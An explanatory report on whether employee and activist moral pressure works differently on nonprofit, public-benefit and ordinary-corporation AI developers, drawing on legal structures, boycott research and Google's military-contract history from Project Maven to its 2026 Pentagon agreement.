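# Does moral pressure from employees and activists work differently on nonprofit and commercial AI developers?

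## What legal forms do AI developers take, and who can put pressure on them?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) include charities, university laboratories and several of the world's most valuable companies. Since at least 2018, employees, former employees and outside campaigners have tried to change what these organisations do, often over military work or safety. Moral pressure is an attempt to change an organisation's conduct by appealing to ethics, usually backed by a threat that it will lose staff, customers, funds or reputation. An insider is a current employee, or a former one who acts on knowledge gained in the job.

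A company that once gave way to such pressure can later resist it. In 2018 Google gave up its part in Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees protested and several resigned. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite a letter of protest from close to 600 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). A spokesperson confirmed that Google had amended its contract (Bloomberg, 2026, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*).

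Google was an ordinary corporation both times, so its legal form cannot explain why the first protest succeeded and the second did not. Current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed layoffs and tighter control of internal communication, and by 2026 Google could also point to rivals that had accepted similar terms. Legal form might still explain differences between organisations. A charity looks more open to ethical appeals because it has no shareholders expecting a return and a court can enforce its public purpose, but very few people have the right to bring such a case.

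### The forms and their duties

A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay its officers reasonable salaries, but it may not issue stock or distribute the surplus to owners. A charity is a nonprofit with a legally protected public purpose. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018) lists three duties of a charity's directors: care (they must inform themselves before they decide), loyalty (they must put the charity's interests above their own) and obedience (they must follow the law and keep to the mission). Obedience is the most useful of these to campaigners, who can argue that a contract violates the charity's purpose as well as their own consciences. Directors can fulfill their duties even if a decision is wrong, as long as they act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe they are serving the charity.

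In the US, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who can remove a charity's directors, stop acts outside its purpose and ask a court to dissolve it. Wyle and Nelson (2006) argued in *A Charitable Catch-22* that attorneys general have too much other work to make such cases a priority. Donors in California usually cannot sue unless they reserved rights over the gift. A charity's directors can sue their fellow directors there, because they are best placed to learn of a breach, according to the ruling in Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Law*. Any members the charity has can also sue, under a statute that the state's supreme court cites in an opinion on the California Courts website. An ordinary employee has no such right but can tip off the attorney general. Carlson and Calder list whistleblowers and former employees among the people who bring mismanagement to light.

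Private universities are charities whose trustees typically choose their own successors, while public universities belong to the state. Students and alumni of both feel entitled to a say, but courts give that feeling little weight. CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* includes a case in which alumni donors, students and a benefactor's heir sued Yale, and the trial court dismissed it.

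A charity can also control a company. The company can then take investors' money and pay them a return, while the charity's directors stay bound to the mission. Europe has more of these arrangements than the US, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* cites the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Among AI developers the example is OpenAI, which has changed form twice. The dates come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and from its chair's announcement, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*:

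- **2015:** OpenAI began as a nonprofit.
- **2019:** The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to pay for larger-scale research.
- **28 October 2025:** The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation took 26% of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest.

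Until that last change, the charity's mission came before profit in every decision. Since then it has done so only in decisions about safety and security, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that a former OpenAI employee helped to organise. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards or halt a model's release.

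The Foundation's and the company's boards have almost the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that, as of September 2026, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, served on the Foundation's board but not the company's. So anyone who asks the charity to overrule the company is mostly asking directors to overrule themselves. The SSC has still used its power. Kolter testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

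A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which applies to both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This requirement gives those people no rights, and directors owe the public no duty on account of the stated benefit. Directors meet the balancing requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its shareholders.

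Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI Group is not listed, so at its October 2025 valuation plaintiffs would have needed about $10 billion of stock. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some Anthropic employees could probably meet the $2 million threshold alone, and campaigners could pool their holdings to reach it. Both groups would still face the lenient test for directors. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026 but had not set a date.

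Anthropic adds its own governance rules to the PBC form. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, this means public shareholders cannot decide a vote. The trustees in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They have reputations outside the company, so campaigners can appeal to them too. Employees get a class of stock that votes on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders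 and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal power that employees of an ordinary company lack.

In an ordinary corporation, directors serve the company and its shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the 2022 sale of Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). He argued that Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duties obliged them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. The PBC form exists to avoid that situation. The two forms differ less in everyday business, because directors of an ordinary corporation have wide discretion and may turn down a contract on ethical grounds, as Google did in 2018, though they have no obligation to do so. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004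 share sale, but the words had no legal force.

The table lists eight developers by their legal form in December 2026. Among them, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, and LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025.

| Form | Developers | Owners | Whom directors must serve | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can sue over the purpose |
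|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity or similar nonprofit | Ai2, LawZero | None | The charity's purpose | Usually the board or members; a US attorney general can act to remove directors | In the US, the attorney general; in California also directors and members |
| University | University laboratories | None if private; the state if public | The university's educational purpose | Trustees if private; often state politicians or voters if public | If private, mainly the attorney general |
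| Company under a charity | OpenAI Group PBC, under the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance | The Foundation appoints and removes; shareholders can remove some | Attorneys general, mainly through the Foundation; holders of 2% of the shares |
| PBC | Anthropic | Shareholders | A balance of shareholders, people affected and the stated benefit | Normally shareholders; at Anthropic the trust elects a majority | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if listed |
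| Ordinary corporation | Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), Microsoft, Meta, xAI (part of SpaceX) | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, though founders control the vote at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Nobody over a public purpose; shareholders over harm to the company |

These eight developers make a poor sample for testing whether legal form matters. The nonprofits are far smaller than the companies. OpenAI is the only developer in the table that has worked under a charity's control, and it grew from a research laboratory into a mass-market business over the same years, so growth could explain a change in its conduct as easily as a change in legal form could.

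### The channels of pressure

Staff can write a letter, resign, leak or organise a union whatever legal form their employer takes. A letter shows managers how many people object, and the one against Google's 2026 agreement eventually drew about a thousand signatures, according to a researcher who spoke to Nolan. When someone resigns, the employer loses a skilled worker and the departure may make news. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who objected to the company's military contracts, had left. Leaks alert people who would otherwise find out too late, as at Google, where the letter followed a leak about the likely deal. A union can make a threat to stop work more credible, although US labour law requires employers to bargain over pay and conditions but generally not over their choice of customers.

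Other channels depend on whether the organisation has customers, shareholders or donors. Customers can boycott a developer that sells something, as some users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT did after OpenAI made its own Pentagon agreement. Divestment (selling shares in protest) and shareholder votes don't work against a charity, because it has no shares, but its donors can stop giving. When campaigners ask a university to divest, they mean its holdings in other organisations. Anyone with an injury of their own, such as a dismissed employee, can sue any of these bodies. Legal form mainly affects who can sue when an organisation betrays its purpose.

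| Channel | Charity or university | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic | Ordinary corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, resignations, leaks, unions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boycott | Only if it sells or charges for something | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divestment | No shares; donors can withhold gifts | Hard while unlisted | Yes | Yes, if listed |
| Shareholder votes | No | Yes, but the Foundation appoints the board | Yes, but public holders cannot decide the result | Yes, but founders can often outvote the rest |
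| Litigation over purpose | Mainly the attorney general | Attorneys general and very large shareholders | Shareholders above a low threshold | No public purpose to enforce |

Staff have the same channels, listed in the table's first row, whatever the developer's legal form. Legal form changes what owners, donors and public officials can do, and it helps staff mainly when they can enlist one of those groups.

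### Levels of concession

A developer that yields can yield a little or a lot. Suppose that staff at an imaginary company, Larkfield, object to its sale of speech-recognition software to a border police force. From least to most, Larkfield could make:

1. **A change of words.** It adds a sentence about privacy to its published principles and goes on selling as before.
2. **A new procedure.** It sets up a panel that must review every police contract before anyone signs.
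3. **Changed contract terms.** It amends the contract so that the police may run the software only on calls for which they have a warrant.
4. **Withdrawal from the activity.** It lets the contract expire and stops bidding for police work.

Real concessions don't always fit these levels neatly. Google reversed its gagging of former staff, which Liguori helped bring about, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). That is a new procedure, but it left the military contracts unchanged. A higher level isn't always worth more, either, since a panel that can refuse contracts may restrain a company better than an unenforceable clause. Google's 2026 agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance, but experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, so it is closer to a change of words than a change of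 terms. Concessions can also lapse. After the Maven protests, Google published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but it took the pledge down in February 2025, less than seven years later.

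## How can moral pressure change what an organisation does?

People who dislike what their organisation does can leave it or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Customers exit by buying elsewhere, and employees by resigning. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes Hirschman's definition of voice as the ability to "change, rather than escape from" an objectionable state of affairs. Letters, petitions and strikes are all forms of voice. When people exit, managers lose customers or staff but don't learn what went wrong. They can learn this through voice, but they can ignore it unless they think the people complaining might leave.

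Hirschman described loyalty as an attachment that keeps people from leaving an organisation at the first disappointment. They stay long enough to complain, which gives the organisation time to correct itself. When leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the people most likely to press for improvement. In one of Hirschman's examples, a public school is in decline, and the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to private schools. Similarly, if the engineers at an AI developer who most oppose military work resign one by one, fewer people will sign the next petition. A group that threatens to resign together can keep pressing for change from inside until it has to act on the threat.

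Belfield argued that AI researchers had a lot of bargaining power, meaning they could harm their employers if the two sides failed to agree. Employers were competing for a limited supply of specialists, and the large technology companies mostly sold to the public, so bad public opinion could hurt them. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, objected that Belfield's handful of famous campaigns could not explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail. They drew on the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who holds that workers need more power to win bigger concessions. For example, a vocal minority of janitors can win a small concession, but nurses who want a hospital to hire many more staff may have to strike.

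### A rule for when managers give way

McAlevey's point leads to a simple rule. Managers concede when they expect resisting to cost more than conceding, or in symbols when

*n* × *r* + *B* + *p* × *L* + *D* > *V* + *F* + *q* × *G*

The left side is the cost of resisting. *n* is the number of people who will leave only if management resists, and *r* is the cost of replacing one of them. *B* is the profit on lost business, *p* is the chance of losing a lawsuit, and *L* is the cost of losing it. *D* is management's discomfort, measured as the sum it would pay to end the quarrel. The right side is the cost of conceding. *V* is the profit on the contract, *F* is the expected profit on future business that depends on it, *q* is the chance that the government retaliates, and *G* is the damage if it does.

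Only *D* depends on whether managers themselves are moved by the moral argument. The rest of the left side depends on how staff, customers and courts respond to it, so a manager who thinks the protesters are wrong may still give way.

The numbers in this example are imaginary, as is Larkfield, the company with the border police contract. If Larkfield keeps the contract, 30 engineers who would otherwise have stayed will leave, and replacing them will cost $300,000 each, or $9 million in all. It will also lose customers worth $3 million in profit. A 10% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit adds $1 million, and the managers would pay $2 million to end the quarrel. Resisting therefore costs $15 million. The contract would bring in $8 million in profit, plus a 30% chance of later police work worth $20 million, which adds $6 million. Nobody is threatening retaliation if Larkfield withdraws, so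 withdrawing costs only the $14 million it would give up. That is less than the cost of resisting, so Larkfield withdraws.

The margin is thin, and changing any one of several numbers reverses the decision:

| What changes | Cost of resisting | Cost of withdrawing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15m | $14m | Withdraw |
| 20 engineers would leave, not 30 | $12m | $14m | Keep the contract |
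| A 10% chance that the government cancels other work worth $50m | $15m | $19m | Keep the contract |
| The contract would earn $80m, not $8m | $15m | $86m | Keep the contract |

With the original numbers, Larkfield withdraws after 27 departures. The threat of retaliation raises that to 44, and the larger contract raises it to 267. A protest big enough to make a company withdraw from one contract can be far too small to make it withdraw from another.

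Larkfield could also compromise between refusal and withdrawal. If it spends $2 million amending the contract so that the police need a warrant, and half of the 30 engineers then decide to stay, the remaining departures cost $4.5 million. Even if the costs of lost business, legal risk and discomfort stay the same, the total is $12.5 million, which is less than either alternative. When a cheap compromise satisfies half of their critics, managers have little reason to satisfy the rest.

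Real managers have to guess most of these figures. Staff have a reason to exaggerate how many of them will leave, and managers have a reason to look unworried. Managers may also refuse a demand they could easily meet because they expect that conceding would encourage further demands.

Organisations can also act in advance to make conceding harder. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, point to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its terms prevent Google from withdrawing its services, so employees could not repeat their success over Project Maven. With such a clause, an organisation that conceded would also face the consequences of breaking a contract.

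### Do nonprofits weigh the costs differently?

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that the ban on distributing profit makes nonprofits easier to trust when donors or customers can't check what they are getting. The people in charge have less reason to cheat, because they can't keep the profit. For the same reason, a charity's directors might be more willing than a company's to give up a contested contract.

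The Larkfield example shows how large this effect could be. If Larkfield were a charity under threat of government retaliation, and its directors felt as much discomfort as the company's managers but cared only a quarter as much about money, they would pay $8 million to end the quarrel instead of $2 million. Resisting would then cost $21 million and withdrawing $19 million, so the charity would drop a contract that the company would keep. But it would still keep the $80 million contract. A charity also has to replace its engineers and fund its work, so the ban on distributing profit should matter mainly when the costs of resisting and withdrawing are already close.

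Worker motivation is a second reason to expect nonprofits to be more open to moral pressure. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak argued in 2005 that people who share an organisation's mission will work hard for it without large bonuses. If the mission changes, the organisation has to pay more or accept less effort. In field experiments in online labour markets, published in 2016, Vanessa Burbano found that workers who saw a message about the employer's social responsibility asked for lower pay than workers who did not. The jobs were short, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to how AI researchers would respond. Still, if 400 employees each accept $10,000 a year less because they believe in their employer, a contract that destroys that belief could add $4 million a year to the wage bill.

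However, this argument applies to any organisation with a mission, including a company. Motivated staff may also be the slowest to leave, because they think the work is important and can't easily find similar work elsewhere. Their employer then has more to lose if they stop believing in the work, but needn't worry as much that they will leave soon.

A mission also does little unless the people in charge back it. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers, who set priorities for software teams, and surveyed 303 people in product management. Commitment from leaders and stated principles were associated with some responsible practices being up to fourteen times more likely. Product managers could review their own team's work without permission, but they needed support from above to carry out an audit or delay a product. The survey relied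 on people's reports about their own workplaces, and employers with committed leaders may differ in other ways, so the fourteenfold figure doesn't establish cause. It fits the idea that staff can use a mission statement effectively only when their leaders already take it seriously.

Nonprofits may also be harder to influence, because they have no shareholders for campaigners to recruit and critics can't vote out a board that chooses its own successors. A charity that relies on one or two donors will probably do what those donors want, which helps campaigners only if the donors agree with the campaign.

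Its leaders may also be too sure of their own virtue. People who have given up higher pay for a good cause can find it hard to believe that they are doing harm. Pi and colleagues describe how a vice-president of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, accused a user of making up a complaint about its chatbot. The charity acknowledged the problem only after more evidence and public scrutiny, and then shut the chatbot down. Companies can be defensive too. In its first account to regulators, the driverless-car company Cruise left out the fact that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. These two cases can't show whether charities are more defensive than companies.

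### Evidence from boycotts and employee campaigns

Researchers have measured boycotts better than most other forms of moral pressure. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that five American newspapers reported against large listed corporations between 1990 and 2005. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 firms (37%) conceded. Firms conceded more often when the boycott attracted media attention and when their sales or reputation had already fallen.

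A later study by King found a lower rate, according to the Kellogg School of Management, where he taught. It covered 133 boycotts of 177 firms over the same years, and about 25% won a concession. Both studies leave out boycotts that national newspapers did not report. Those probably failed more often, so the true success rate is likely even lower.

Boycotts damage firms more through media coverage than through lost sales, which don't seem to be why firms concede. The typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", King said in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*. In the Kellogg figures, the target of a lasting boycott saw its share price fall by an average of 0.7% for each day of national media attention. According to BYU News' *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, King and other researchers also looked at 342 protests covered by The New York Times.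 The target's share price fell by 0.1% for every paragraph of coverage. The number of protesters made no difference, and boycotts did no more damage than other protests. Newspapers probably give more space to more serious accusations, so some of the fall may be due to the accusation itself. Even so, a few employees with a newsworthy story may harm a listed company more than a large protest that gets little coverage. Coverage can't harm a charity in this way, because a charity has no share price.

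Firms under pressure often try to repair their image without giving campaigners what they want. Some make what McDonnell and King call prosocial claims, advertising their good values while avoiding the subject of the complaint. *Keeping Up Appearances*, which King co-wrote, finds that firms with a reputation for virtue are especially likely to answer a boycott with more socially responsible activity. On the scale of concessions, this is at best a change of words. A developer proud of its mission may therefore respond quickly to protest but keep the contract being protested.

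Governments react to boycotts as well. McDonnell et al. found that politicians returned a larger share of campaign contributions from companies facing a boycott. Those companies also received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts. Officials were avoiding association with controversial suppliers, which gave those companies more to lose by resisting the boycott. When staff object to work for the government itself, officials may instead punish a supplier that gives in to its staff.

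Employee campaigns have had some clear successes. In the 1990s employee groups began to press large American companies to offer benefits to same-sex partners. A 2008 article by Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford traced how the practice spread. Companies that were open to activism tended to adopt it first, and others followed once companies known for resisting activists had adopted it too. A concession by a stubborn employer may therefore persuade more of its rivals than a concession by one that often gives way. But partner benefits were cheap and did not lose the companies any major customers, so they are a poor guide to whether a developer will give up a large defence contract.

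In a 2006 article, Charles Eesley and Michael Lenox studied environmental campaigns against American firms. Firms were more likely to comply when the campaigners were powerful relative to their target and when the demand seemed legitimate. That fits the decision rule, with legitimacy working partly by making managers themselves uncomfortable. These studies are almost entirely about companies, so we can't tell from them whether a charity would have conceded sooner.

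### What records of protest in technology show

The largest record of protest by technology workers is an online archive called Collective Action in Tech, which former tech workers, union organisers and a sociologist built mainly from news reports. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, found that 25 of more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020 involved AI. Ten of the 25 opposed specific corporate contracts. Others concerned the pay and treatment of people who label data or are managed by an algorithm.

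Workers mostly object in ways that require little of them. Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions from the archive that concerned ethics, and 73 of them were letters or petitions. Only 11 were protest strikes. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153 up to March 2025. Leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22%, and lawsuits made up 16%. Most of these workers were not trying to change what their employer sold. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, at 28%, while war and Palestine together accounted for 14%.

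Reported actions at the two companies peaked in the late 2010s, but they were still common across the industry in 2021. Anway reports in *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* that the archive recorded nearly 70 that year, compared with one in 2012. Some of that growth may reflect more press interest.

Protests over ethics can also lead to labour activism. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at a technology company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together creates solidarity among staff and conflict with management. If so, a manager who considers only immediate resignations will underestimate the consequences of resisting protesters' demands.

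It is often hard to tell which pressure changed an organisation's decision. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, but Amazon kept selling it. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd had led to protests across the country, IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business. The next day Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use, which it later extended indefinitely. Boag and colleagues credit years of research and activism with making the halt the safe choice. The employees' letter may have helped, but it wasn't enough on its own, and nobody can know whether Amazon would have made the same decision without it.

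Pi and colleagues looked beyond the workplace, at 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI. They concluded that an institution's own costs and alternatives can matter as much as the visibility of the protest, or more. Four of their cases ended within a year:

- Stanford University dropped an algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines.
- The British government withdrew an algorithm that had graded school exams.
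- The National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot.
- The South Korean company behind a chatbot called Lee-Luda shut that down too.

A private university, a government, a charity and a company all gave way quickly. In each case the harm was obvious, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation had little to lose by stopping. That counts against legal form as the main explanation for how they responded, though none of the four was asked to give up a valuable contract. Pi and colleagues also warn that campaigners' victories are often partial and that institutions can reverse them.

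All these records have serious selection problems. They depend on what the press, mostly the English-language press, noticed. Seven American companies account for 58% of the actions in the archive that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan used. When Abdalla compared his own list with the archive, only about 40% of the actions overlapped, so both must miss a great deal. Pi and colleagues took some of their cases from an earlier study of algorithms that institutions had abandoned, so their sample probably includes too many successes. The records also miss cases where managers quietly turn down a contract because they expect trouble, since there is no protest for newspapers to report.

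The data also include few nonprofits. Abdalla's list covers only two companies. The archive's AI cases include a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over suspected weapons research, but one university isn't enough to estimate a success rate. None of these datasets compares how often nonprofits and companies concede.

### Four predictions

The decision rule and the evidence on boycotts suggest how AI developers might respond to moral pressure. Because there are so few nonprofit developers, the cases can more easily contradict these predictions than confirm them.

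1. Developers of every legal form should give up small contracts more readily than large ones. A developer that gave up a contract worth much of its income, with few staff or customers threatening to leave, would count against the rule, unless its leaders had come to share the objection.
2. Staff should have most influence when they are hard to replace and can move to an employer whose conduct they prefer. They should lose influence after layoffs, or once the main rivals have accepted the same work.
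3. Developers that advertise a public mission should be quick to offer new principles and review procedures. They should be no quicker than others to withdraw from valuable work.
4. Charity status should matter mainly in close cases, or when someone with formal power over the charity, such as an attorney general, a major donor or a director, takes the protesters' side. If staff petitions alone regularly persuaded charities to drop work that companies kept under similar pressure, legal form would matter more than the rule implies.

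## What have staff protests over military work achieved at Google?

Google's staff have won one clear victory over military work, against Project Maven in 2018, and the company has since reversed most of its concessions. Under a contract won in September 2017, Google was to spend 18 months helping the Pentagon analyse video from its 1,100 drones, partly so that the military could better aim its strikes on the Islamic State. Google got the work through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and The Intercept described this arrangement in 2018 as an attempt to conceal Google's role.

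Executives played down the contract, saying it was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been only about 0.2% of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2018.

### How staff ended Project Maven

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's Maven contract with the Pentagon in March 2018. Google had avoided most military work until then, and many employees were shocked. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On 1 June, about three months into the campaign, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that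 the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven".

Six days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. They ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October 2018 the company also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the Principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

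The protest probably caused Google to drop Maven. Gizmodo reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company, and Google had no other obvious reason to drop a project it expected to grow so much. The resignations alone can't explain the decision, because replacing a dozen people would have cost only $3.6 million at the $300,000 per engineer in the Larkfield example. Managers presumably worried more about bad publicity and how many other signatories might leave. JEDI is weaker evidence of what staff can achieve. Amazon was the favourite and Google lacked certifications, so Google gave up only a small chance of winning.

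Google's withdrawal from Maven ranks at the highest level on the scale of concessions, but it covered only one project. Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out, and it didn't promise to refuse other military AI contracts. The protesters changed what their employer did, but they didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI for this work. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the project. The military has since used Maven to select targets in the Iran conflict, with help from Anthropic's Claude model, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

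### How Google took back its concessions

Google was absent from the Pentagon's largest cloud contracts for about four years. In December 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI, as The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* recounts. The Principles allowed this, since they banned particular uses of AI but not the sale of general computing services to the military.

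Meanwhile, managers had made protests harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees who disliked a contract then had fewer ways to find out who agreed with them.

Google also began to punish disruptive protest. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. On 16 April 2024 employees who opposed the contract held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. No Tech for Apartheid, the group that organised the protest, said the total reached about 50 within a week. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption, but the organisers said some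 had only been nearby.

The protesters won no concession. Managers who resist a protest usually worry about losing the employees involved, but Google's managers fired them, presumably to deter others. The managers also had little room to concede because the contract banned withdrawal.

A month later, staff at Google DeepMind tried a quieter approach. Google had bought the London-based AI laboratory in 2014 after promising its founders not to use its technology for military purposes. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, about 200 employees urged Google to drop its military contracts. They made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The Maven letter had attracted a similar share of Google's workforce, then about 85,000 people, but the DeepMind letter had no visible effect. One difference is that the public didn't hear of the DeepMind letter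 until Time reported it in August. If firms give way mainly because of media coverage, as the research on boycotts suggests, a private letter puts little pressure on them.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Meta and OpenAI had dropped similar restrictions the year before, according to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*. Google's pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Nobody outside the company could enforce it, although Google also set up a procedure in 2018 for checking new projects and deals against it.

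### The campaign to stop the 2026 agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. In February it threatened to penalise Anthropic, which insisted on keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hundreds of Google employees joined OpenAI staff in signing a public letter supporting those limits.

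Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, spent the next two months trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. In January, after federal agents shot two people dead during an immigration crackdown, he had initially wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies, but the company had already ignored a large petition about this. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains why he didn't try to organise a mass resignation. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, because its AI work depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought even a group of senior people could easily break up, since management could offer each of them a large bonus to stay. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that leaving would achieve anything.

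So Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-led the work on Gemini, its main family of AI models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Pichai would have to listen if Dean threatened to leave.

Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, though Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* gives the number only as over 100. Dean and other Google employees did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It would exclude certain uses, such as choosing targets without human control, and set up a seven-member body to review contracts. The cloud business would hold two seats, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai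 could overrule the body, but Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report if he did.

Over lunch in March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never gave him an assessment. Throughout March, other senior managers assured Turner that Google wouldn't accept the Pentagon's terms. Such assurances probably weakened the campaign, because employees who believed them had no reason to risk their jobs.

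The campaign may have made the Pentagon hesitate. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief added to the officials' worries. So the 2018 protest was still affecting Google's reputation with an important customer eight years later, but there is no sign that the hesitation improved the terms of the agreement.

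On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google couldn't see what the military did with its models on a classified network, so refusing was the only way to ensure the models did no harm. One of the people behind the letter told the Financial Times that the Maven protest had inspired them (also published in The Irish Times as *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026). Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg.

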